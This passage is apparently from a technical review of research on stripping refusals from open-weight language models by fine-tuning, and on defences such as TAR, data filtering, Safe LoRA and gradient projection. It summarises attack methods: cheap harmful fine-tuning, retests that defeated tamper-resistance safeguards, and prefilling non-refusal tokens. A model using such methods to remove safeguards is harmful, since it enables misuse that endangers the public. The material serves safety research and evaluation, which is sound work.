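The first results appeared in October 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This cost less than $0.20 and raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Later that month, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama 2-Chat models, including the largest, with 70 billion weights, using one GPU and spending less than $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests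 in two tests and largely kept its general abilities.

An experiment in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) gave a similar result. Training only on harmful examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 96% in all five chat models tested. The training and test requests seem to come from the same collection, so the rate may be lower on unfamiliar requests.

These attacks require few resources because pretraining has already given the model the knowledge to answer harmful requests, so an attacker mostly has to change how the model's replies begin.

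### Training a model against its attacker

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it still works after someone has tried to remove it by changing the model's weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build such safeguards with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can run hundreds of training steps, but has far less compute than training a new model would take.

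They applied TAR to two kinds of safeguard in Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the model's refusals, and a restriction on knowledge meant to leave it unable to answer expert questions about biological, chemical or computer security while keeping its other abilities.

TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. If the goal is to protect refusals, this safeguard is the model's existing safety training. To restrict knowledge of a subject, TAR's software trains the model to produce activations that resemble random noise when it processes text on that subject.

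The software then attacks its own model. It fine-tunes a copy of the current weights θ for a few dozen steps, as an attacker would, which gives a new set of weights, attack(θ). A tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, measures how far the attack succeeded, and the software adjusts the original weights so that the attack would do worse next time. It repeats this with attacks drawn from a varied set, for 750 rounds in the knowledge experiments and 100 in the refusal experiments. Overall, TAR looks for weights that minimise

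λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two terms. L_retain is the usual next-token loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. Without this term, TAR could defeat every attacker by filling the weights with noise.

Computing exactly how a change in the weights θ affects the attacked weights, attack(θ), would require backpropagating through every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as adding a fixed change Δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ. It can then compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to θ.

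The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's own training loss. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack soon recovered. They then maximised entropy instead, which means spreading the attacked model's predictions over as many tokens as possible, and this eventually worked throughout the simulated attacks. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, which favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

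They tested the knowledge safeguards on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge indirectly. Random guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method of removing knowledge, and gives averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| WMDP accuracy | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
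| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, which is a high price for a general-purpose model.

By its developers' own figures, TAR mainly protects against the recovery of knowledge, and an attacker can still remove most of the refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even before the attacks, the TAR model scored lower for general conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1. Three other defences did worse than ordinary Llama after the attacks, although two of them used different base models.

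### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) retested TAR's knowledge safeguard and an earlier defence called RepNoise, using the developers' released weights. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

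The simplest retest changed only the random seed. The original RepNoise tests always presented the training examples in the same order, so they gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR, two of which had reportedly failed completely. The best of five runs of each attack raised biosecurity accuracy above 60%, close to that of the original Llama.

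The published TAR results lay within the range of these runs, so the original measurements were not wrong. They were less useful because an average over attacks describes a typical attempt, whereas an attacker can make several attempts and keep the best model.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used public library, and a slightly different training schedule consistently defeated TAR. TAR seemed to work largely by making the first steps of an attack unstable, so it did little to stop an attack that avoided the instability. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that a LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard, which is a serious weakness because LoRA is the cheapest way to attack a large model.

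The format of the test questions could also hide knowledge the model still had. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the full replies, it scored over 45% without any attack. The developers then released a second version after finding that biology text had got into the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

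The second version no longer had this problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The perplexity of these replies, measured with a separate small model, was 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the original Llama. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, the school maths test, compared with the original's 74.4%. The safeguard against one kind of misuse had also weakened the model's ordinary refusals, and the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

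Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims, similar to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is informative even though it doesn't mean the safe is unbreakable. The claims for TAR have become narrower, from resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps in an earlier version of the paper to hundreds in the later one.

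Test methods have improved since then. *TamperTest*, a 2026 framework, measures a model's safety and abilities throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, so researchers can see when a defence fails. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even this kind of test is too narrow for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards without training it further.

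### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning cannot bring back dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

Their filter had to process hundreds of millions of documents with little computation, so it first checked each one against a list of specialist terms. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the rest and removed those that seemed to contain relevant knowledge. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, between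 8% and 10% of the total.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on WMDP biosecurity questions with the answer options hidden. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about the filtered-out subject, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the post-training defences compared withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

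Whether resisting 10,000 steps is enough depends on what limits the attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at around $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but argue that good training data would be harder to obtain. Making WMDP and its accompanying datasets reportedly cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. Their argument is plausible for an individual working alone, but much less reassuring for a well-funded group with its own experts.

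Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models answered well, and they might do the same if a search engine supplied the information. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from answering well, but no combination of defences still worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

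Filtering pretraining data doesn't make a model more likely to refuse. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction tuning, and the tests measured their knowledge rather than their willingness to use it. O'Brien and colleagues also examined other researchers' models, pretrained on data with harmful and toxic text removed, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of documents, while a willingness to insult people or help with a crime requires no special knowledge. Developers can therefore use filtering to limit what an attacker gains by removing refusals, but they need another method to protect the refusals themselves.

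### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Developers can also measure how dangerous a model would be without its refusals, on the assumption that someone will remove them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its gpt-oss models, before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments.

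The researchers imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, relevant data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same. In other experiments, they also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or computer hacking.

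Measuring only the released version of a model can mislead. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after the malicious training it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. However, even the specially trained model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The biology model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The hacking model improved little. It solved none of the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints, and it failed mostly because of general problems such as poor use of time and tools. Removing refusals couldn't help with these exercises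 because the released model had never refused them.

OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which the company expects a model to give significant help with severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach this level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also used the results to assess how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

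The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers gave only gpt-oss the malicious training. But the study could also have underestimated the model's worst case, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology text that OpenAI had removed from pretraining. OpenAI had also cut several other biology datasets by about half. The filtering seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as would be expected from its general ability. Partial filtering may do much less than the thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

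Using existing models as the standard creates a more general problem. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They add that even small open models could reach the High level if capabilities keep improving at a similar pace, in which case a test like theirs would count against release.

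OpenAI's study was unusual when it appeared. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month earlier, found no sign in public documents that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested what their models could do without safeguards. Meta, for example, generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

### Safeguards in fine-tuning services

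A company that runs a fine-tuning service never hands over the weights, so it can inspect the training data, control the training, test the finished model and monitor how people use it.

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it screened uploaded training data with its moderation software and a system based on GPT-4, but the attack with 10 harmful examples still got through. By 2025, the company's documentation also described testing each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocking any model that failed too often in any category. This may be the safety evaluation that Fraser and colleagues saw in their training log. Data screening still has limits, because training data can weaken refusals even when no single example looks harmful.

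A provider can also change the training itself. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), a method that doesn't require the provider to read the customer's data.

Lu and colleagues first examined why earlier defences fail. Some defences keep the weights close to the original. In one test of such a limit, the weights stayed about the same distance from the original while the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%. Limiting how far the activations could move didn't work either. Other defences block particular harmful directions of change, but an attack confined to a single random direction in each matrix still succeeded every time. A model has so many weights that there are many ways to change them that produce the same harmful behaviour, so blocking some still leaves many others.

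All these routes end at the same place. The model chooses its next token from the final vector h that comes out of the last layer, so SBR tries to hold that vector still. Before tuning, the provider runs the original model on a few harmful requests, called anchors, and stores the final vector for each. During tuning, it adds a penalty to the customer's training loss:

L_total = L_task + λ · (1/K) Σ ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²,

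where x′ is one of K anchors, h₀(x′) is its stored vector, h(x′) is the vector from the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The customer's examples can change everything else, but the model pays a price if it starts to respond differently to the anchors.

Lu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four harmless tasks with harmful examples mixed in. After ordinary tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 70.7% of test requests on average. SBR with eight anchors reduced this to 5.7%, with the same average score on the tasks. The best earlier defence in the comparison, which limits changes to the model's output probabilities, reduced it to 25.1%. With SBR, the rate stayed below 10% when harmful examples were up to 30% of the data, and a single anchor was nearly as effective as eight. In the original model, the final vectors for harmful requests were close to the anchor and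 those for harmless requests were further away, which may be why so few anchors are enough. Applying the penalty to a middle layer failed because the later layers could undo its effect.

SBR may be weaker than these results suggest. Its penalty acts on the vector just before the reply begins, so it directly controls only the first token. Chat models often continue a harmful answer once they are given its opening, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR does not directly prevent jailbreaks. The anchors, the attacker's examples and the test requests also came from separate parts of one dataset, which may make the defence look more general than it is. All these results come from the developers, and TAR also looked strong until other researchers reran its tests.

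SBR also depends on the provider running the training. According to the conference summary of *Safety Anchor*, the model stays safe "no matter how its internal settings are altered", but someone who has downloaded the weights can train them without the penalty. The defence in *Learning to Stay Safe* has the same limitation. It adjusts the strength of a safety penalty during training, and it kept attack success close to its original level. Such methods can protect a service from its customers, or help people who want to keep their own model's refusals, but they don't stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

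## Can a model be fine-tuned without losing its refusals?

Someone who fine-tunes a chat model for a legitimate purpose usually wants it to learn a new skill and still refuse harmful requests. Gentler training settings or weight averaging may be enough. For cases where they aren't, researchers have proposed many methods that protect refusals by changing the training data, the weight updates, the loss or the finished model.

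Most tests of these methods add openly harmful examples to the training data, because this weakens refusals a lot and makes any protection easy to measure. An ordinary user's data contains few or no such examples, so results on clean data are more relevant here.

### Adding safety examples to the data

The simplest method is to add harmful requests with safe replies to the training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, reports that if about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model often replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That figure applies to teaching refusals during instruction tuning. The share needed to keep existing refusals depends on the other training data and the quality of the safety examples.

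*DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples while training three chat models on GSM8K. A few examples from the safety dataset Aegis greatly reduced the attack success rate, but other safety datasets gave quite different results. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes raised the rate again, possibly because the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk they covered.

A moderate share of safety examples can also be too little. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) took a news-classification dataset in which 10% of the examples were harmful and added as many safe examples as harmful ones. After tuning on this data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still failed on 16%, 46% and 85% of the prompts in three safety tests. Longer training can weaken the protection too. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the same model had an attack success rate of 7.6% after five epochs on GSM8K without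 safety examples and 4.5% with them. After 20 epochs, the rates were 14.5% and 13.5%.

The main drawback is over-refusal. *DataRx* found that safer models generally also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the training data consisted only of jailbreak prompts with safe replies. In an 8-billion-weight model, the attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to 2–3%. But the model also refused 74–84% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, up from 20–22%, and 32–36% of plain harmless prompts, up from 4.5%. Over-refusal was even worse in a 3-billion-weight model.

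The wording of the safety examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on replies that state a refusal, replies that only explain what is wrong with the request, and replies that do both. Models trained only on explanations refused harmless requests least often, with anywhere from 256 to 2,048 safety examples. This may be because models easily learn to attach a stock apology to any request that looks suspicious.

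### Safe LoRA: projecting the finished adapter

A user who has no safety data can instead look at the weights. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between the chat model and its base version, computed separately for each matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

V contains everything that turned the base model into a chat model, including its safety training. Hsu and colleagues assume that changes resembling V are safe and that changes unlike V are risky. After ordinary LoRA training, they project the adapter's change ΔW onto the directions in V:

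ΔW_projected = CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

To keep as much of the new skill as possible, the method replaces ΔW with its projection only where the two differ enough that their cosine similarity is below a threshold.

Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, so each matrix is a column of two numbers. Let V be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let the threshold be 0.35.

| Adapter's change | Projection onto V | Cosine | Change that Safe LoRA keeps |
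|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.89 | (2, 1) |
| (2, −1) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.18 | (0.24, 0.32) |

The first change points in roughly the same direction as V, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged. The second is nearly at right angles to V and loses more than 80% of its length.

If V is a square matrix with an inverse, which it isn't in this small example, the exact formula makes C the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. In practice Hsu and colleagues use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It gives the same result in the example because V has length one there. In general it is not a true projection, since it also rescales the change, shrinking it when V is small.

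Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by weakening the adapter. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every adapted matrix, the attack success rate fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, the same as the original model's. The conversation score returned to 6.34, close to the original 6.31. Undoing the fine-tuning would have given much the same result.

The test on clean data is more encouraging. Hsu and colleagues trained the same model to summarise dialogues and projected only seven matrices, about 11% of those adapted. The attack success rate fell from 9.7% to 3.9%, and the summaries matched the reference texts slightly better, with the word-overlap score rising from 49.6% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning had done little harm to the safety of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and projection lowered its attack success rate only from 7.3% to 7.0%, while its summary score fell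 by 1.4 points.

Hsu and colleagues also report that on Alpaca, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%, while adding safety examples cut it only to 80%. The comparison is unfair because they added only ten safety examples to some 50,000 examples from Alpaca. In every experiment, they set the number of safety examples at 10% of the 100-example harmful dataset.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that correcting some layers after training and leaving others disrupts features that the layers learned together. They use the same difference V during training instead, with a penalty on the part of each change at right angles to it:

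L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In tests on news classification with up to 20% harmful data, AsFT gave harmful replies to 4.1% of prompts on average, compared with 6.8% for Safe LoRA and 21.5% for ordinary LoRA. It was also about 3 points more accurate than Safe LoRA. With clean data, however, ordinary LoRA had a rate of only 2.4%, and AsFT lowered it to 1.6%.

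Yang and colleagues support their penalty by noting that harmful training moves the weights almost exactly at right angles to V. But nearly any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost at right angles, and useful skills may also lie in directions perpendicular to V.

### Removing the conflicting part of each gradient

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* proposes safety-preserving fine-tuning, which corrects each update. At every step, the software computes one gradient for a batch of the user's data and another for a single safety example, the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" with a short refusal.

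If the product of the two gradients is zero or positive, the update doesn't make the refusal less likely, at least to a first approximation, and the software applies it as usual. If the product is negative, the software arranges the safety gradient as a matrix for each group of weights and finds its k strongest directions with the singular value decomposition. These directions form the columns of a matrix U. The software then subtracts the part of the task gradient G that lies along them:

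G_new = G − UUᵀG.

For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the only safety direction is (0, 1), removing the component along the safety direction leaves (3, 0). The model still learns from the first component but no longer moves against the safety direction.

This reduces task performance only slightly if safety takes up only a few directions, as the researchers found. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared norm, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. One safety example gave nearly the same main directions as a whole batch. Values of k between 10 and 20 worked best, and much larger values lowered maths accuracy.

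The table shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI after five epochs of fine-tuning on GSM8K or a dataset of database queries, neither of which contains harmful examples.

| Model and task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety-preserving | Task score, ordinary → safety-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% → 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% → 98.0% |
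| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5% → 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6% → 85.1% |

These are the best clean-data results of any method here. Surprisingly, Mistral became far safer than it was before fine-tuning, even though the method only removes harmful parts of an update. The researchers attribute this to some task updates that happen to favour refusing, which the method keeps. But a model that had become more likely to refuse requests in general would produce the same numbers, and the main results include no measure of over-refusal.

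### Holding the refusal words in place

A different way to protect refusals is to change the loss, so that training itself discourages their loss. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, do this for just three words that chat models use when they refuse: "I", "cannot" and "can't". The model's raw score for a token, before the rescaling into probabilities, is called a logit. The method adds a penalty whenever the logits of these words move away from the original model's:

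L = L_task + λ · (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ (ℓ_original − ℓ_tuned)²,

where ℓ is the logit of the k-th refusal token at position t of a training example, and T is the number of positions. The method needs no safety data, because it applies the penalty to the user's own examples.

Bach and Tran trained two models on Alpaca for one epoch with LoRA. The table gives the share of harmful replies and includes SaLoRA, the safety-oriented adapter mentioned earlier. The last column shows the version that protects only the word "I".

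| Model and rank | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | Penalty on "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, rank 16 | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, rank 32 | 31.7% | 14.5% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rank 16 | 13.8% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rank 32 | 14.5% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The surprisingly large effect of one word fits the evidence that chat models refuse mainly through their first few tokens. The protection may be equally shallow. It is also incomplete, since a token's probability depends on the logits of all the other tokens, and "I" can become less likely even if its own logit stays fixed. Bach and Tran say that constraints on tokens may not be enough for full protection.

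The evidence that the penalty preserves skills is harder to interpret. On common-sense reasoning, models trained with the penalty averaged 67.5% at rank 32, compared with 50.8% for ordinary LoRA. But ordinary LoRA reached 66.8% at rank 16, so its training at rank 32 was probably unstable, and the penalty may have helped mostly by stabilizing it. Fine-tuning on this dataset barely affected safety with any method.

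### Tightening the limit when the data looks risky

A more general penalty keeps all of the model's output probabilities close to the original ones, but a strong penalty slows learning and a weak one protects little. *Learning to Stay Safe* therefore adjusts its strength from batch to batch. The loss is

L = (1 − β) · L_task + β · L_KL,

where L_KL is the KL divergence between the tuned and original models. The software sets β from a risk score s between 0 and 1:

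β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s.

If β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with a risk score of 0.05 gives β = 0.14, so the model mostly learns the task. A score of 0.95 gives β = 0.86, which holds the model close to the original.

The score can come from a language model that judges the replies, or from a simple classifier applied to the original model's activations at the end of the prompt. In the researchers' tests, such classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests well, with results above 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5.

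After training on 300 openly harmful examples, five models had attack success rates between 1.7% and 9.1%. A rival method with a fixed constraint gave 4.3% to 14.0%, so much of the protection doesn't depend on adjusting the constraint. Adjusting it could even be a weakness with ordinary data. Lists and maths problems can weaken refusals although they look innocent, as He and colleagues found, and a classifier that looks for harmful requests would probably give them a low score, which would loosen the constraint.

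### Limiting the number of failures

Penalties and constraints usually control an average over many safety examples. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out that an average can hide serious failures. They measure the degradation Δ for each safety example, the loss on the safe reply after fine-tuning minus the loss before.

Take 100 safety examples and two tuned models. In the first model, Δ is 0.08 for every example, so each safe reply is about 8% less likely than before. In the second, Δ is 0 for 92 examples and 1 for the other eight, whose safe replies are 63% less likely. The average is 0.08 in both cases, and a limit of 0.1 on the average would accept both models. Entesari and Fazlyab instead require that

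(number of examples with Δ > τ) / n ≤ α,

where n is the number of safety examples, τ is the largest acceptable degradation and α is the share allowed to exceed it. With τ = 0.1 and α = 5%, the first model passes and the second fails, because 8% of its examples exceed the limit.

A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the software replaces it with a smooth overestimate, the average of max(1 + b(Δ − τ), 0), where b sets the slope. If the next update would break the limit, the software corrects the update as little as needed to stay within the limit.

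However, the approximation undoes part of the idea. In the main experiments b is 10 and τ is 0.1, so the expression simplifies to max(10Δ, 0). Requiring its average to be at most 0.05 therefore limits the average increase in loss to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This keeps the number of bad failures low, but only through a very strict limit on an average, which would also reject the first model in the example.

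Entesari and Fazlyab gave each model extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows averages over three runs with Qwen-3.5-4B and GSM8K. SafeGrad is another method that corrects gradients when the task conflicts with safety.

| Model | Harmful replies | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| After extra safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
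| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Limit on failures | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Safe LoRA and AsFT kept harmfulness low, but the model learned no maths, which supports the suspicion that projection can cancel much of the fine-tuning. The new method did better, but only brought accuracy back to about the original model's level. No method in this test kept both the new skill and the refusals. The conflict between the two almost disappeared on easier tasks. When the models learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the limit on failures gave 34.0% harmful replies and 95.7% accuracy, compared with 54.6% and 97.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

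### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A developer can try to restore a model's lost refusals without repeating the training. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) begin with the claim that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. They measured six models' loss on a set of harmful examples before and after fine-tuning, and the two were strongly correlated, at 0.77 to 0.99. For the data used in fine-tuning, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.55.

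This is weak evidence for the claim. The correlation measures whether the examples with the highest loss before fine-tuning still have the highest loss afterwards. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, but harmful text would be more likely and the model could still have lost its refusals. The low correlation on the other data is unsurprising, since the training was meant to change the loss on that data.

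The repair itself doesn't depend on the claim. It uses a "forget set" of harmful examples, on which the loss should rise, and a "retain set" of task examples, on which the loss should stay about the same. The update is

Δθ = H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the retain set, or how quickly that loss gets worse as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the step small in directions that matter for the task and larger in directions that don't. If g is (1, 1) and the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the step is (0.1, 1). The full matrix would be far too large to compute for a language model, so Bach and colleagues approximate it and change only the adapter's weights.

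After one epoch of LoRA training on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful replies to AdvBench prompts had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%. The repair reduced it to 3.0%, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA and 8.1% for SaLoRA. The repair raised the loss on Dolly from 1.2 to 1.3, still below the 1.9 measured before fine-tuning, so the model kept most of what it had learned. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repair reduced the rate of harmful replies from 24.7% to 1.5%.

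The restored refusals were less robust than the original ones. When Bach and colleagues started each reply with four tokens that didn't refuse, the repaired Llama model gave harmful replies in 63.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model. A test that only counts refusals to plain requests would miss this difference.

### What each method needs

These methods aren't all practical for some users. Safe LoRA needs the base version of the chat model, which some developers don't release. Other methods need safety data or more computing time.

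| Method | When it acts | What it needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | During training | Often hundreds of examples or more | Training on the added examples |
| Safe LoRA | After training | Base and chat weights, no data | Very little |
| Safety-preserving fine-tuning | During training | One safety example | 28% more GPU time in the researchers' test |
| Penalty on refusal words | During training | The original model's logits | An extra pass through the original model |
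| Adaptive regularisation | During training | The original model's outputs and a risk classifier or judge | An extra pass, plus the risk scoring |
| Limit on failures | During training | 5,000 safety examples in the tests | About twice the time per step |
| Curvature-aware repair | After training | Harmful examples and task examples | Gradients and curvature estimates |

With LoRA, the extra pass doesn't require a second copy of the model, because the software can switch the adapter off.

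### Why published scores can't be ranked

The harmfulness rates from these studies are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Before fine-tuning, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.3% in *Learning to Stay Safe*, 1.5% in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* and 55.3% in Entesari and Fazlyab's study. Entesari and Fazlyab used prompts from BeaverTails and counted a reply as harmful if a classifier gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4. The other two studies used HEx-PHI and different judges.

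The judge can also distort comparisons between methods in the same study. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that keyword matching misses some refusals by fine-tuned models, and that the number missed depends on the model's style. A method that preserves the usual "I cannot" will then look better than one whose model refuses in other words. This is a particular concern for methods that protect those words, although Bach and Tran used a safety classifier for their Alpaca results.

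The results of unprotected fine-tuning vary just as much. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 86.7% in Hsu and colleagues' experiment and a harmful-reply rate of 23.7% in Bach and Tran's. Hsu and colleagues trained for five epochs with batches of five examples and used keywords to count successful attacks. A protective method tested on the first model can therefore achieve a far larger reduction in harm than one tested on the second without being any better.

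The same defence can therefore seem to work in one study and fail in another. Lisa, which alternates between task data and safety data, left Llama-3.1-8B with an attack success rate of 12.6% in one of these studies and 69.0% in another, after different kinds of harmful fine-tuning. Both studies used Lisa as a baseline, and the researchers had more reason to find good settings for their own method. A developer choosing a method has to compare the candidates on the actual task, with the same prompts and judge, and count over-refusals as well as harmful replies. The comparison should include ordinary fine-tuning at a gentler setting, which may leave little for the other methods to fix.

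## Do quantised models still refuse?

Many people who never fine-tune a chat model still run a changed version of it, because they download someone else's quantised build. Since 2024, researchers have audited these builds by giving them and the original model the same safety tests. 8-bit builds usually behave much like the original. Results for 4-bit builds range from almost no change to the loss of most refusals, and a build that has lost its refusals can still do well on tests of general quality.

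### The first audits

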